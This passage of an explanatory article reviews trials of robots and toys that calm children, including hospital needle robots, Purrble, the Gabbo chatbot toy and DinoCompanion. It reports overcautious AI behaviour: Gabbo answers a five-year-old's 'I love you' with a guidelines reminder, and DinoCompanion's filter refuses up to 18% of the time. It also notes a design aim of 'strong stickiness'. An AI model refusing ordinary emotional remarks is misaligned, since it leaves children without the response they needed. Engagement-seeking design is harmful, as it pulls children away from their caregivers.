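Children rated the empathic robot higher for understanding and having feelings (7.2 out of 8 compared with 4.7) and for making the needle hurt less (7.5 compared with 4.9, p = .026). But the three groups did not differ significantly in the pain and fear children reported at the time, or in the scores observers gave from video. The children may have been judging whether they liked the robot, or the robot may have changed how they remembered the needle, which would matter the next time they needed one.

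Children with the distracting robot had the worst average scores for pain and fear at the end, worse even than children with no robot. Trost and colleagues decided not to continue with the distracting robot, and they treat the empathic robot's lead as consistent evidence against distraction alone. That interpretation is far too confident for a study with about ten children per group. None of the children in the empathy group had previously had more than 15 intravenous lines, compared with six of the ten who had no robot and four of the ten with the distracting one. Children with a long history of needles may well find another one harder. The empathic robot also taught breathing and explained the procedure, so any benefit could have come from preparation.

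Hsu and colleagues pooled five trials that reported pain scores. The table shows each group's average score, with the standard deviation (how widely the children's scores spread) in brackets.

| Trial | Children | Robot group | Comparison group | Pain, robot group | Pain, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | 86 | Nao: breathing and dancing | Standard care | 2.71 (2.96) | 3.74 (3.08) |
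| Lee-Krueger | 103 | Nao: breathing | Standard care | 2.74 (2.96) | 2.76 (2.97) |
| Jibb | 40 | Nao: coping strategies | Nao: dancing | 1.00 (2.30) | 1.40 (3.00) |
| Okita | 18 | Robotic seal, with mother | Robotic seal, alone | 2.78 (1.92) | 5.13 (2.30) |
| Trost | 21 | Empathic IVEY | Standard care | 1.55 (0.30) | 2.47 (0.40) |

From these, Hsu and colleagues estimate that robots reduce pain by 0.89 points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 1.32). They advise caution, but the result is weaker than they suggest. Trost's small pilot accounts for 85.1% of the weight because the standard deviations listed for it are about five to ten times smaller than those of the other trials. If those figures were right, the difference between the groups would have been overwhelming, yet Trost and colleagues found no significant difference. Hsu and colleagues may have mistaken a standard error, which is always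 smaller, for a standard deviation.

Two of the other trials gave the robot to both groups, so they can't show what a robot adds. Okita's is the only one of the five that found a significant effect on pain. In that trial, girls who played with Paro, a furry robotic seal, reported less pain and anxiety when their mother joined in than when they were alone with it. Only 18 girls took part, but the result fits the evidence from phone calls and video links better than it fits the idea that a robot relieves pain.

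Foster, Stinson and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing a socially assistive robot to the paediatric emergency department*, cite another meta-analysis with almost the reverse result. Across ten trials of needle procedures with 815 children, robots significantly reduced anxiety and attempts to avoid the needle, but not pain or fear. Hsu and colleagues found no significant effect on anxiety, and think they disagree with earlier reviews because they used only children's own ratings, while the earlier reviews also included ratings by observers.

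That explanation matters when judging any distraction, because a child who has stopped protesting may still be scared. Ali's trial has the same pattern, with less visible distress but no clear change in the pain children reported. Robots seem better at making children look calm than at making them feel better, though the trials are small and most observers must have known a robot was in the room.

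Rossi and colleagues provide the best sign that a robot can also calm a child physically. Hsu and colleagues report that in this study, the robot Nao entertained children aged 3 to 10 with songs, stories and jokes for 15 minutes while they waited to see a doctor in an emergency department. Cortisol and heart rate fell significantly in the 36 children who had the robot, compared with 37 who did not. However, the study did not involve needles, and an adult telling jokes might have done as well.

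Cheaper distractions work too. *Efficacy of psychosensory interventions for the management of pediatric pain* describes a Turkish trial with 80 children aged 3 to 6, in which those who had a finger puppet during a blood test scored much lower for distress (9.1 compared with 15.6). In an Australian trial with 252 children, virtual-reality glasses roughly halved both pain and fear ratings. The Nao robot costs between $7,500 and $13,000, so it would have to do more than distract children to justify its price.

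Foster and colleagues are trying to build a version of the Nao robot that responds to how anxious the child is. It uses a camera to estimate the child's anxiety and planning software to choose its next action, though a researcher with a tablet can confirm or correct the estimate. Before the procedure, the robot helps the child prepare and choose a way of coping. It distracts the child during the needle, then praises them and talks over what happened, so that they remember it more positively.

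Hospital staff who helped design the robot asked that it not talk over them and that they be able to stop it at once, for instance if it told a joke while a child was crying or kept dancing while a child had a seizure. Reliability is also a concern, since Ali's robot had technical problems in 60% of sessions by Hsu's count and about a third by Foster's. Foster's team tested the new system with 25 children to find and fix such problems, not to measure comfort. According to the International Association for the Study of Pain, the team has since completed a randomised trial and expects a modest effect on distress.

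### When calming is enough

A tantrum over a toy and fear of a needle differ mainly in what the child could gain from staying with the feeling. The girl who wants her car back can learn to ask for it, wait or get over it, and she will have another chance to practise tomorrow. A child with a needle in their arm can't change what is happening, and it will soon be over. Keeping still also makes it less likely that the child will need another needle. Trost and colleagues cite a study in which 28% of patients needed three or more attempts.

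A parent or nurse is usually in the room too, and can explain the needle beforehand and comfort the child afterwards. The distraction then fills only the middle of the episode, whereas a phone handed over during a tantrum can easily fill all of it.

Calming alone is therefore a reasonable goal when an upset is short, the child can do nothing about the cause, and an adult is dealing with it. In hospital, dealing with the cause includes treating the pain. *Acute Pain Management in Children* recommends methods such as robots and virtual reality only in addition to pain medicine. Otherwise, a well-distracted child may complain less and get less medicine than they need.

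Children with cancer or another long illness need repeated needle procedures, and calming them each time is not enough. Trost and colleagues note that painful procedures can leave children more sensitive to later pain and more inclined to avoid medical care. Like children who have tantrums, these children have a reason to learn a way of coping and many occasions to use it. Foster and colleagues cite a study, with positive results, that used a robot to counter chronically ill children's pain-related memory bias, the tendency to remember pain as worse than it was. If that result holds up, talking with a child after the needle may help more at the next visit than having the robot dance during the procedure.

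Radesky accepts that parents will sometimes use a device to keep a child occupied, for example while travelling or working. A device may also be the better choice when a parent is about to start shouting. The parent can often make up later for what the child misses by being distracted. Once the cartoon is over, the father can tell his daughter that she was angry about the car and help her ask her brother for it.

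## Purrble, a soft toy that the child has to soothe

Purrble is a small furry toy with a simulated heartbeat. The heartbeat starts out fast, and the child has to stroke the toy until it slows. Like a cartoon, Purrble draws a child's attention away from an upset, but only if the child takes part rather than just watching.

Petr Slovak of King's College London and his colleagues spent two years developing the toy with children, parents and specialists in preventing mental illness. They wanted to help children manage emotions at home without first sending their parents on a course. Even a shortened version of Incredible Years, a well-known parenting programme, took 12 to 24 weekly sessions of two and a half hours. Committee for Children, an American non-profit that develops lessons in social and emotional skills, and the company Sproutel then turned the prototype into a commercial toy. *Design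 not Lost in Translation* (2021), a case study of that process, describes the device as "perhaps best understood as a socially assistive robot". *A Socially Assistive Robot for Outpatient Eating Disorder Waiting‐List Support* notes that the toy has no screen, artificial intelligence or internet connection.

### How the toy works

Purrble comes with a story in which it is an anxious creature that needs kind attention from humans. *Investigating the Feasibility, Acceptability, and Appropriation of a Socially Assistive Robot* describes how the toy switches on when a child picks it up, and a motor inside it vibrates like a racing heart. Sensors in its back, ears and feet register touch, and a gyroscope registers movement. Calm stroking and hugs gradually slow the heartbeat, and eventually the vibration changes to a steady purr. This can take less than a minute. If the child shakes the toy or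 presses its ears, the heart races again. The toy also sighs, coos, giggles and grunts as the vibration changes.

Purrble responds to how the child handles it and can't detect the child's mood. It purrs when a furious child strokes it slowly, and its heartbeat races when a cheerful child shakes it. It is less sophisticated than a toy that tries to recognise emotions, but it can't misidentify sobbing as laughter. The child can use it without instructions and without explaining anything to it.

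### Why caring for something might calm a child

The designers expect the toy to work at three levels. At the first, stroking it draws the child's attention away from a quarrel or worry, and the pleasant sensation calms the body, much as stroking a pet might, although the palm has few of the nerve fibres specialised for gentle stroking. At the second, the child feels responsible for the creature and keeps returning to it, as children did with the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet of the 1990s. At the third, which takes longer, a child who has repeatedly calmed down this way comes to believe that feelings can change, and spends less time brooding on them or hiding them.

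Slovak also thinks that the act of caring helps. In an article from King's College London, he says that the toy shifts the child towards a "caregiver" perspective, "which itself is known to help emotion regulation". His trial protocol cites a study by Doré and colleagues in which people who helped others regulate their emotions went on to regulate their own better. But those participants were helping people, and soothing a toy may not have the same effect.

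### A week at home

Slovak and his colleagues first tried a version of the toy with 14 families, who typically kept it for about three days. *A Smart Toy Intervention to Promote Emotion Regulation in Middle Childhood* (Theofanopoulou, Isbister and colleagues, 2019) describes a later trial in which 11 children aged 6 to 10, from ten British families, had a hand-made prototype for about a week. Seven of the families lived in the most deprived fifth of areas in England. A researcher interviewed parents and children, and the toy recorded each touch.

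All the parents thought the toy calmed their children, and ten of the 11 children said they had used it on purpose to calm down. After one boy's brother ordered him out of their bedroom, the boy ran in past him and started stroking and hugging the toy, which he said made him feel "overjoyed". Four children used the toy when they were in pain, including one who held it while his mother brushed his hair.

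The toys recorded an average of 75 minutes of active use a day, but only 44 minutes a day over the last three days. The novelty may have been wearing off, or the children may have finished exploring the toy and begun to use it only when they needed it. The logs can't show which explanation is right, because a sensor might also respond to a toy being jostled in a bag.

The children became very attached to their toys. They named them, and some made them beds or clothes. When the researcher came to collect the toys, most children asked to keep them or hid them. After the first three children reacted like this, the researchers added to the story that the creature would go home to its family. They also phoned the parents over the following weeks, and no parent reported lasting distress.

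Theofanopoulou and colleagues present these results as a test of whether children would use the toy, and the children did. The study had no comparison group and did not measure the children's ability to regulate emotion before or after. No one recorded heart rate or cortisol, so the evidence that the children's bodies had settled comes from reports by the children and by parents who knew what the toy was for.

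### A trial with children, still without results

Slovak, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *An In Situ, Child-Led Intervention to Promote Emotion Regulation Competence*, described plans for a randomised trial that would be much more informative. They planned to recruit American children aged 8 to 10 who scored at least 10 out of 40 on a questionnaire about emotional and behavioural difficulties but were not in treatment. They calculated that they needed 120 families, although the abstract mentions 134 children.

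Half the children would get Purrble and half would get an ordinary plush hedgehog of similar size that came with the same story about an anxious creature in need of care. Parents in an online test had rated the hedgehog more appealing than Purrble. The comparison is demanding because any advantage for Purrble would probably come from its response to touch, not from its softness or the story. The researchers decided against using switched-off Purrbles because families might find the real toy online and conclude that theirs was broken.

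For four weeks, parents would report each evening how well their child had coped that day, including how easily the child calmed down after an upset. Further questionnaires would follow one and six months later. All the families would keep their toys, so a better score might only mean that a child calmed down more easily with Purrble at hand. The protocol leaves laboratory tests to later work.

The main data collection finished in May 2021, and the researchers expected to publish in 2022. As of October 2026, no results appear to have come out. A copy of the trial's registry entry, *An In-situ, Child-led Intervention To Promote Emotion Regulation Competence* (2021), lists the trial's status as unknown and the entry's last update as March 2021. Strangely, the report of a 2026 trial, with Slovak as corresponding author, says that nobody had previously run a randomised trial of Purrble's efficacy.

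Researchers leave trials unpublished for many reasons, including poor data and lack of time, so the missing results don't show that the toy failed. But disappointing results are less likely to be published. According to the protocol, Slovak is also one of the toy's designers and had a consultancy agreement with Committee for Children. Until the results appear, parents should treat Purrble's effect on children as untested.

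### A trial with young adults

The published trial, *A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), analysed data from 153 LGBTQ+ young people who had thoughts of self-harm and were about 20 years old on average. All of them had one session of safety planning, in which a person works out their warning signs, ways of coping and sources of support. Researchers then sent a Purrble to 76 of them, and the other 77 got one at the end of the study.

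The main outcome was participants' own rating of their difficulty regulating their emotions. In the table, higher scores mean more difficulty. The starting scores come from weeks 1 to 3 and the final scores from weeks 11 to 13. The last column adjusts for starting score, age and gender identity.

| Measure | Purrble: start | Purrble: end | Waiting: start | Waiting: end | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
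|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulties with emotion regulation | 27.9 | 25.3 | 28.4 | 28.6 | −3.04 (−4.92 to −1.16) |
| Depression | 15.4 | 13.4 | 14.7 | 15.2 | −2.60 (−4.02 to −1.19) |
| Anxiety | 13.8 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 13.2 | −1.35 (−2.66 to −0.04) |

The report calls the effect on emotion regulation medium to large, based on a partial eta squared of 0.07, meaning that the toy accounted for about 7% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained. The difference between the groups is about 0.4 standard deviations of the final scores, which most researchers would call small to medium. About 29% of the Purrble group improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 14% of the waiting group. Self-harm did not differ significantly between the groups.

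These are respectable results for a toy that cost the researchers about £25, but the waiting group was a much weaker control than the hedgehog, because its members had no toy at all and knew they were missing out. The advertisements for the trial showed pictures of Purrble, so people who like fluffy toys may have been more likely to sign up. The researchers also tested whether hope, loneliness or shifting attention explained the benefit, and found no significant difference between the groups in any of the three. Shifting attention is central to the designers' account of how the toy works, so this result counts against that account, at least for this age group. The researchers did not follow the participants beyond week 13, so we don't know whether the benefit lasted.

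None of this is evidence about small children. A 20-year-old can notice that they are feeling worse, remember that the toy might help and go to find it. They can also put their feelings into words, which a small child is still learning to do.

Some participants told the researchers they felt guilty about not using the toy, and the researchers reassured them that they could switch it off. Such guilt may still matter for children, because an eight-year-old who believes the toy is frightened and alone might feel worse about leaving it in a cupboard.

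### Talking about the creature's feelings

Before the 2019 study began, parents described paying more attention to how their children behaved than to how the children felt. They mostly expected the children to calm themselves, or else distracted them. A toy that got these families talking about feelings would therefore add something.

*Exploring Technology-Mediated Parental Socialisation of Emotion* (2022) draws on interviews with 29 parents whose families had had the toy for at least a month. According to a later summary in *They Don’t Come With a Handbook* (Theofanopoulou, Antle and Slovak, 2024), parents in some of these families seemed to change how they reacted to their child's emotions and talked about them. In the rest, the child mainly used the toy alone to calm down.

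The toy could start such a conversation. It comes with a card suggesting that parents help their child explore how Purrble is feeling. A mother might ask what could have frightened Purrble, and then whether her son's heart ever beats like that. Many children would find this easier than being asked directly why they hit their sister. But the interviews had no comparison group, and the parents who had these conversations may already have been inclined to talk about feelings. The researchers concluded that the toy would need more features to involve more parents.

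The toy could also give parents a reason not to soothe the child themselves. Half the parents in the 2019 study sometimes told their child to use it. One mother described saying softly to her angry daughter, "Go and get Winter", the toy's name. That could be good coaching, like suggesting that a child who is bored in a queue count red coats, or it could become a way of sending an upset child off to cope alone. That depends on what the mother does next, which the study did not observe.

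### Co-regulation, a tool or a comfort object?

Soothing Purrble could be called co-regulation because the child and the toy appear to affect each other. The child's stroking slows the toy's heartbeat, and the slower heartbeat may calm the child, who then strokes more gently. *Introducing a Smart Toy in Eating Disorder Treatment* describes patients' feelings towards Purrble as including "mutual emotional regulation".

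Soothing Purrble isn't co-regulation in the strict sense, since the toy's agitation is only simulated. A parent also starts from the child's state, whereas Purrble's heart races at the start however the child feels. The child watches how the toy reacts and decides what to do next, as Marchette advises parents to do with a child. Practising this may well teach a child something about gentleness and patience, but meanwhile nobody is doing it for them. The toy also can't help with whatever upset the child. The boy who ran past his brother felt better, but they still had to agree on who could use the bedroom.

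Purrble would count as co-regulating in the functional sense if it left children better able to handle later upsets. Theofanopoulou and her colleagues did not expect to see this within a week, and no results have been published from the trial that might have shown it.

Purrble is better described as a tool for self-soothing. The child decides when to use it, and it rewards slow, gentle movements that may be calming in themselves. Putty and jars of glitter work in a similar way, but Purrble also gives the child feedback. One boy liked to upset the toy on purpose so that he could make it purr again. His mother thought it gave him control over the toy's emotions that he lacked over his own. He may have been practising how to calm down at a time when nothing was wrong.

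The weakness of such a tool is that a child needs some self-control to use it. One mother said that the toy didn't come to mind when her child was really angry, and only helped once the child had begun to cool down. A parent can pick up a screaming child who is too upset to stroke a toy.

The remaining possibility is that Purrble is a comfort object. In 1953, the English paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott described how babies adopt a particular blanket or soft toy, which he called a transitional object. It stands in for the mother when she is away and helps the baby move from feeling at one with her to accepting that she is a separate person. The baby can love or mistreat the object, but nobody else should change it, and in time the child loses interest in it.

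Several parents in the 2019 study compared Purrble to the blankets and soft toys their children had once relied on. Young people in the 2026 trial said similar things, according to *Purrble Use Among LGBTQ+ Young People With Self-Harm Experiences*. Winnicott even thought such an object must seem to have some life of its own, for instance by giving warmth or moving. But Purrble, unlike a blanket, seems distressed when the child neglects it. A stranger also invented the toy and its story, and the children who tested it were well past the age Winnicott had in mind.

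The hedgehog trial could help decide whether Purrble is a tool or a comfort object. If children with the hedgehog did as well as those with Purrble, a soft object and a story would seem to be enough without the electronics. If Purrble did better, its response to touch would matter, as one would expect of a tool. Purrble may also be a tool for one child and a comfort object for another.

Winnicott thought a comfort object could not replace a parent's care. He thought it kept its power only while the child had a reliable parent to be reminded of, and lost its meaning if the parent stayed away too long. If Purrble works this way, it will help children who already have someone to comfort them more than those whose parents are seldom available.

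## Gabbo, a talking toy, and the mirroring of feelings

Unlike Purrble, the soft toy Gabbo, from the American company Curio, contains a chatbot, so a child can tell it how they feel. In principle it could then mirror the feeling by naming it or showing it back, as parents do many times a day. Psychologists have a detailed theory of what children learn from mirroring. When University of Cambridge researchers filmed young children with Gabbo, the toy mirrored their feelings badly, though partly for reasons that had little to do with feelings.

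### How a parent's face might teach a baby what it feels

In biofeedback training, an adult watches a display of something they can't normally sense well, such as the tension in a muscle. The display changes as they tense and relax, and they gradually learn to notice and control the tension without the display. Gergely and Watson (1996), in *The social biofeedback theory of parental affect-mirroring*, argue that a parent's face serves as this kind of display for a baby's emotions.

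On their account, babies have emotions from the start but can't tell which one they are having. An angry baby's heart races, its muscles stiffen and it screams, but it doesn't yet know that these changes belong together. Suppose its father pulls an exaggerated scowl when the baby is angry, and hardly ever when it is content. The baby picks up this pattern by detecting contingency, as it does when it notices that its mother has stopped responding over a video link. After many repetitions, it becomes sensitive to the bodily changes that bring on the scowl. It also forms a secondary representation, a mental version of the father's expression that stands for the baby's own anger. The child can later use this to recognise anger and think about it.

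The difficulty is that a scowl usually means the person scowling is angry. Gergely and Watson's answer is that the father marks his scowl by exaggerating it, so the baby can tell that he isn't showing his own anger. Because the scowl follows the baby's own behaviour, the baby attributes the anger to itself. And because nothing bad follows a mock scowl, the baby learns that marked expressions, like events in pretend play, don't have the consequences of real ones.

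The psychoanalyst Peter Fonagy later worked with Gergely to build the idea into a wider theory of mentalising, which means understanding behaviour in terms of thoughts and feelings. In this version, the parent has to do some guessing before mirroring the child. *Marked mirroring* (2012), an explanation from the children's mental health charity Anna Freud, describes a mother who hears her baby cry and considers whether he is hungry, has a dirty nappy or needs winding. She then holds his gaze and gives him an exaggerated frown.

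Mirroring can go wrong in two main ways. First, a parent may leave out the marking. A mother who is terrified by her baby's crying may show real terror, so the baby sees a second frightened person and becomes more upset. Second, a parent may mark the wrong feeling, for instance by treating an angry baby as if he were tired, and the baby may learn the wrong label for his anger. Fonagy and his colleagues associated the first failure with later trouble controlling emotions and the second with a sense that one's feelings are empty or false. Gergely and Watson described their own ideas about such long-term consequences as speculation.

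### How strong is the evidence?

There is fairly good evidence that the form of a parent's response matters, and much less that marking teaches babies to recognise their feelings.

For *The functional architecture of mother-infant communication* (2016), Murray, De Pascalis and colleagues filmed mothers and babies face to face between one and nine weeks after birth to find out whether babies become more sociable because their mothers respond to them at all, or because of how their mothers respond. They counted the babies' smiles, sounds and early speech-like mouth movements, and coded what each mother did next.

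Mothers responded to only about 28% of what their babies did. How often they responded made no difference to how sociable the baby was at the next visit, two weeks later. But the more mothers mirrored their babies' social expressions, the more sociable the babies became, even after the researchers accounted for how sociable they already were. Responding with a smile and an attention-getting cue, such as raised eyebrows, had about half as large an effect. When mothers used the same cues without smiling, babies became relatively less sociable.

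If that is right, a toy could respond instantly to everything a child does and still lack what matters. A parent who misses most of what a baby does, but mirrors some of it, seems to do better.

However, the study has serious gaps as a test of Gergely and Watson's theory. Murray and colleagues measured sociability, not whether babies understood or managed their feelings. They used "marking" to mean drawing attention to what the baby had done, which isn't the same as signalling that an emotion belongs to the baby. The mothers also mostly mirrored pleasant behaviour, although the theory depends on parents mirroring distress too. They mirrored about 16% of the babies' social expressions and less than 8% of their expressions of distress.

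Other studies raise the same doubt. *Disentangling the Dyadic Dance*, a systematic review of research on mothers and infants, describes work by Bigelow and Walden in which mothers mirrored their babies less in the reunion after a still face, when the babies most needed comfort, than in the play before it. Perhaps parents mirror mostly in good moments and rely on touch and movement in bad ones. In *Early maternal mirroring predicts infant motor system activation during facial expression observation*, researchers measured nine-month-olds' brain activity while the babies watched faces. Babies whose mothers had mirrored them more at two months showed more of the activity associated with making movements. But sad faces also produced this activity, even though the mothers had rarely mirrored negative expressions, so mirroring can't be the only way babies come to respond to a face.

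Some results do fit the theory. In 2001 Maria Legerstee and Jean Varghese found that three-month-olds were better at distinguishing their live mother from a replay of her when she mirrored them a lot. The systematic review also reports a study by Kim and colleagues in which mothers who were secure in their own close relationships used marked mirroring more than twice as often as mothers who were insecure and dismissive. Both findings are correlations, and neither shows what a baby learned about its own feelings.

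Researchers could test this better by training some parents to mark their mirroring more clearly and others to respond more often in any way they liked, then comparing their children a year or two later. Marked mirroring plausibly teaches children about feelings, but without such a test, it's reasonable to be cautious about claiming that a toy harms a child by lacking it.

### Fourteen children meet Gabbo

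Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of Cambridge's Faculty of Education studied a different age group in their report *AI in the Early Years*, published in March 2026. According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, it was the first systematic study of how toys with human-like conversation might influence development up to age five. They had little earlier work to build on. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* screened 346 search results and found only seven relevant studies, with little or no evidence about effects on children's development or mental health.

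Goodacre and Gibson surveyed people who work with young children, then held focus groups and workshops with some of them and with 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo at London children's centres, and afterwards interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help them talk. Rachel Sim reports in *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns* that the children were aged three to five and that the toy's chatbot came from OpenAI. The research focused on highly disadvantaged areas.

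Children of this age have words for some feelings, so mirroring does not have to rely on an exaggerated face. A parent can say "you're cross because it fell", and the word "you" shows whose feeling it is. A toy with a voice and no moving face could in principle do this too.

The children often treated Gabbo warmly. They hugged and kissed it and told it they loved it, and one suggested playing hide-and-seek together. Goodacre points out that this may just have been imagination, a sensible caution since children also kiss teddy bears that can't talk. But unlike a teddy bear, Gabbo claims to be the child's friend.

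Talking to the toy was harder. It sometimes ignored children who interrupted it, and it mistook parents' voices for the child's. Several children became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to be listening. It was also bad at playing with more than one person and at pretending. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject.

If marking is a kind of pretending, a partner that can't accept an imaginary present may also struggle to mirror a child's feelings with a mock-tragic "oh no!". *Mentalizing Bodies*, a paper on psychotherapy, similarly describes a parent's imaginative behaviour as vital to both playful and comforting moments. But chatbots can easily write pretend dialogue, and Gabbo's refusal may have come from an instruction not to claim abilities it lacks, which its makers could change.

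### "I'm sad"

In the study's best-known exchange, a three-year-old told Gabbo, "I'm sad." The toy replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going", and asked what to talk about next. The researchers suggest this may have signalled to the child that the sadness was unimportant.

By Gergely and Watson's standards, this was a very poor answer. The toy responded to the child's sadness with happiness, and presented that feeling as its own instead of the child's. It then encouraged the child to move on, as a cartoon does, but wasn't a good distraction.

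However, Gabbo had picked up the parent's follow-up question, "You're sad?", rather than simply ignoring the child's "I'm sad." A cheerful toy that is asked whether it is sad can sensibly reply, "I'm a happy little bot," so the chatbot may have been working properly but responding to the wrong words.

The parent's question was a simple form of mirroring, because it named the feeling and whose it was, and invited the child to say more. The parent was already giving the child what the theory recommends when the toy talked over the question, so the toy would have helped more by staying silent.

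When a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", the toy gave a stranger answer: "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." This time mishearing alone can't explain the reply, which would have been a poor response to almost anything a five-year-old might say. The wording suggests that it came from a safety measure intended to stop unsuitable conversations and was written for adults.

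The toy's designers do face a difficulty. "I love you too" would have been warmer but untrue, and people in the focus groups were already worried that children would form one-sided relationships with toys. One practitioner described a toy that children "think loves them back, but doesn't". A better answer might be "That's a lovely thing to say. I'm a toy, so I can't love people, but I like playing with you." If a toy can't like anything, dropping the last clause would be more honest, and a five-year-old would probably not mind.

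### What better hearing would fix

In a talking toy of this kind, software usually detects when the speaker has finished, turns the sound into text and passes it to a language model, which writes a reply for a synthetic voice to read out. An error at any stage affects everything after it. The text also leaves out tone of voice, so "I'm fine" looks the same whether a child says it cheerfully or through tears.

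Many of Gabbo's failures came from the early stages, and engineers can probably reduce them. Software can learn to separate a child's voice from an adult's, wait longer for a three-year-old to finish, and stop talking when someone interrupts. Models that process sound directly can also use tone of voice. A toy that heard the wrong person doesn't show that no machine can respond to sadness.

Even with perfect hearing, Gabbo would fail in other ways. Suppose it had heard "I'm sad" correctly and answered, "I'm sorry you're sad. Do you want to tell me about it?" That would be a decent reply, but the toy wouldn't know that the child's grandmother had just gone home, or that the child says "I'm sad" whenever lunch is late. A parent often knows these things already, while the toy would have to ask, and many three-year-olds can't explain why they are upset. The roboticists Noel and Amanda Sharkey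 have likewise argued that recognising an emotion is of limited use to a carer who doesn't know its cause.

A toy could find out more by watching and remembering the child. With a camera, it might see the grandmother leave or notice a trembling lip, and with a record of past conversations it might learn about the late lunches. But to understand most upsets, it would have to record a great deal of the child's life, and many of the parents already worried about what a toy might record and where the recordings would go.

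The toy would also have to repair its mistakes, as parents do in Tronick's account. Gabbo's suggestion that everyone should keep having fun gave no opportunity for this. If the toy had asked "Did you say you're sad?", the child or the parent could have corrected it.

### What fourteen children can't show

Goodacre and Gibson deliberately kept the study small so that they could watch each child closely. This suits finding out what can go wrong but doesn't show how often it does, especially since the quoted exchanges are striking ones. The children were also meeting the toy for the first time. With more time, some would probably have got better at talking to it and others would have lost interest.

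The study used only one toy and had no comparison group that played with an ordinary soft toy or a different chatbot. It also didn't measure how well the children managed their emotions, before or after. We don't know how upset the child who said "I'm sad" was, and some three-year-olds say they are sad to see what happens.

Goodacre's main worry is that children may start telling a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and then get no comfort from either. The fear is reasonable and resembles the argument that tablets displace practice at handling frustration, but a short session with a parent nearby can't test it. Researchers would have to leave the toy with families for some months and record whether the children took fewer of their troubles to their parents. Some children might also find it easier to say "I'm sad" to a person after practising with a toy.

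Most parents and educators thought such toys could help with communication skills. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* describes a survey, focus groups and a workshop with the early years sector. But the participants were mainly afraid of effects that nobody yet understands, especially on privacy and safeguarding. Their fears seem reasonable given how little research there is.

### Training a robot to respond better

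A general chatbot that responds badly to children's feelings could be trained on examples of good responses. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DINOCOMPANION*, tried this with a dinosaur-shaped robot that has a camera and a touch sensor. They collected recordings of 128 pairs of caregivers and children aged two to ten, in situations that included play, feeding, distress and reunion after separation. From these they produced 125,382 short, rated clips.

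Each possible response had two ratings. One, from 1 to 7, was for how much the raters preferred it, and the other, from 0 to 4, was for how risky it was. The training method rewards responses according to a simple formula:

value = preference − λ × risk, where λ = λ₀ × (1 + u)

Here λ₀ is the weight given to risk, which Wang and colleagues initially set to 0.45, and u is the system's uncertainty. The system estimates u by making the same prediction several times and checking how much the answers vary.

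In an invented example, a child says that nobody likes her. Raters give the reply "Then I'll be your best friend for ever!" 6 for preference and 2 for risk, and give "That sounds hard. Shall we tell your dad?" 5 for preference and 0 for risk. If the system's uncertainty, u, is 0, the first reply scores 6 − 0.45 × 2 = 5.1, slightly more than the second, which scores 5. If u is 0.5, λ rises to 0.675 and the first reply scores only 4.65, so the safer second reply scores higher. This is a sensible rule for a machine that often misjudges children, provided that its uncertainty estimates are reliable.

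The researchers built a benchmark of 47,382 clips covering ten skills to test the robot's software, and 25 child development specialists judged the clips. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100. Wang and colleagues started from Qwen, a general model, so comparing the first two columns shows what their training changed.

| Skill | Qwen, before training | DinoCompanion | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
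|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions | 40.9 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 55.9 |
| Responding to emotions | 29.8 | 37.6 | 48.3 | 61.2 |
| Giving comfort and encouraging exploration | 60.3 | 73.0 | 66.5 | 75.3 |
| Adapting to the child's attachment style | 20.7 | 59.5 | 35.7 | 34.5 |
| Remembering earlier interactions | 34.3 | 45.8 | 31.3 | 38.6 |
| Detecting signs of insecure attachment | 78.0 | 69.7 | 75.8 | 86.5 |
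| Average over all skills | 41.4 | 57.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |

Fifteen experts who attempted 500 of the tasks averaged 72.3. DinoCompanion had the best average of any model, and its training helped it adapt to different children. But on responding to emotions, the skill closest to mirroring, it scored well below both GPT-4o and Gemini. It was only slightly better than GPT-4o at recognising emotions, and its training made it worse at detecting signs of insecure attachment. Wang and colleagues present the robot as better than its competitors at giving comfort and encouraging exploration, although Gemini scored higher in their own results.

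A company that chose software by its average score could also end up with a less safe version. When the researchers removed the penalty for risk, the average rose from 57.2 to 60.4, but the system's ability to detect risk collapsed.

The benchmark may also overstate the robot's ability. Wang and colleagues describe both the training clips and the benchmark clips as coming from 128 pairs of caregivers and children. If these were the same families, the software may have been tested on children who were also in its training data, and it might do worse with other children. The general models did not have this advantage. They are also old by now, and newer ones may well score higher.

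DinoCompanion's score for recognising emotions fell by 19.8 points without the camera, compared with 8.1 points without speech. A toy designed for sound alone, like Gabbo, might do better than this implies, because a system trained to use a camera is bound to do worse without one. But the result fits the experiments with toddlers, who were more content when they could see their parent as well as hear them. Faces seem to matter both for recognising a child's feelings and for keeping the child content.

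DinoCompanion's refusal rates help explain how a toy might answer "I love you" with a reminder about guidelines. DinoCompanion replaces any response it rates as too risky with a child-friendly refusal. At the setting the researchers recommend, it refuses 9% of the time and lets through 1.2% of high-risk responses. A stricter setting lets through only 0.3% of high-risk responses but raises refusals to 18%. Emotional remarks are probably harder to judge than most, so a toy with a strict filter may refuse most often when a child says something important. A refusal that sends the child to a parent would be much better than one that changes the subject.

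Even a perfect score would show only that specialists approved of the responses. Whether a response helps a child also depends on its timing and on the relationship, so a mother's clumsy sentence can work because her child knows what she means. Wang and colleagues report no results for children's behaviour, so we don't know whether any child calmed down sooner with the robot, let alone coped better the next day. In their design notes, they also aim for "strong stickiness", meaning that children keep coming back. This aim is common in commercial products but hard to reconcile with attachment theory, in which a secure base helps a child to move away from it.

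### Rules for toys that claim to be friends

Goodacre and Gibson want regulators to limit how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. They also recommend clearer privacy policies, tighter control over other companies' access to AI models, and safety labels like the kitemarks on other products. Of the early years practitioners they surveyed, 69% said the sector needed more guidance, and nearly half didn't know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children.

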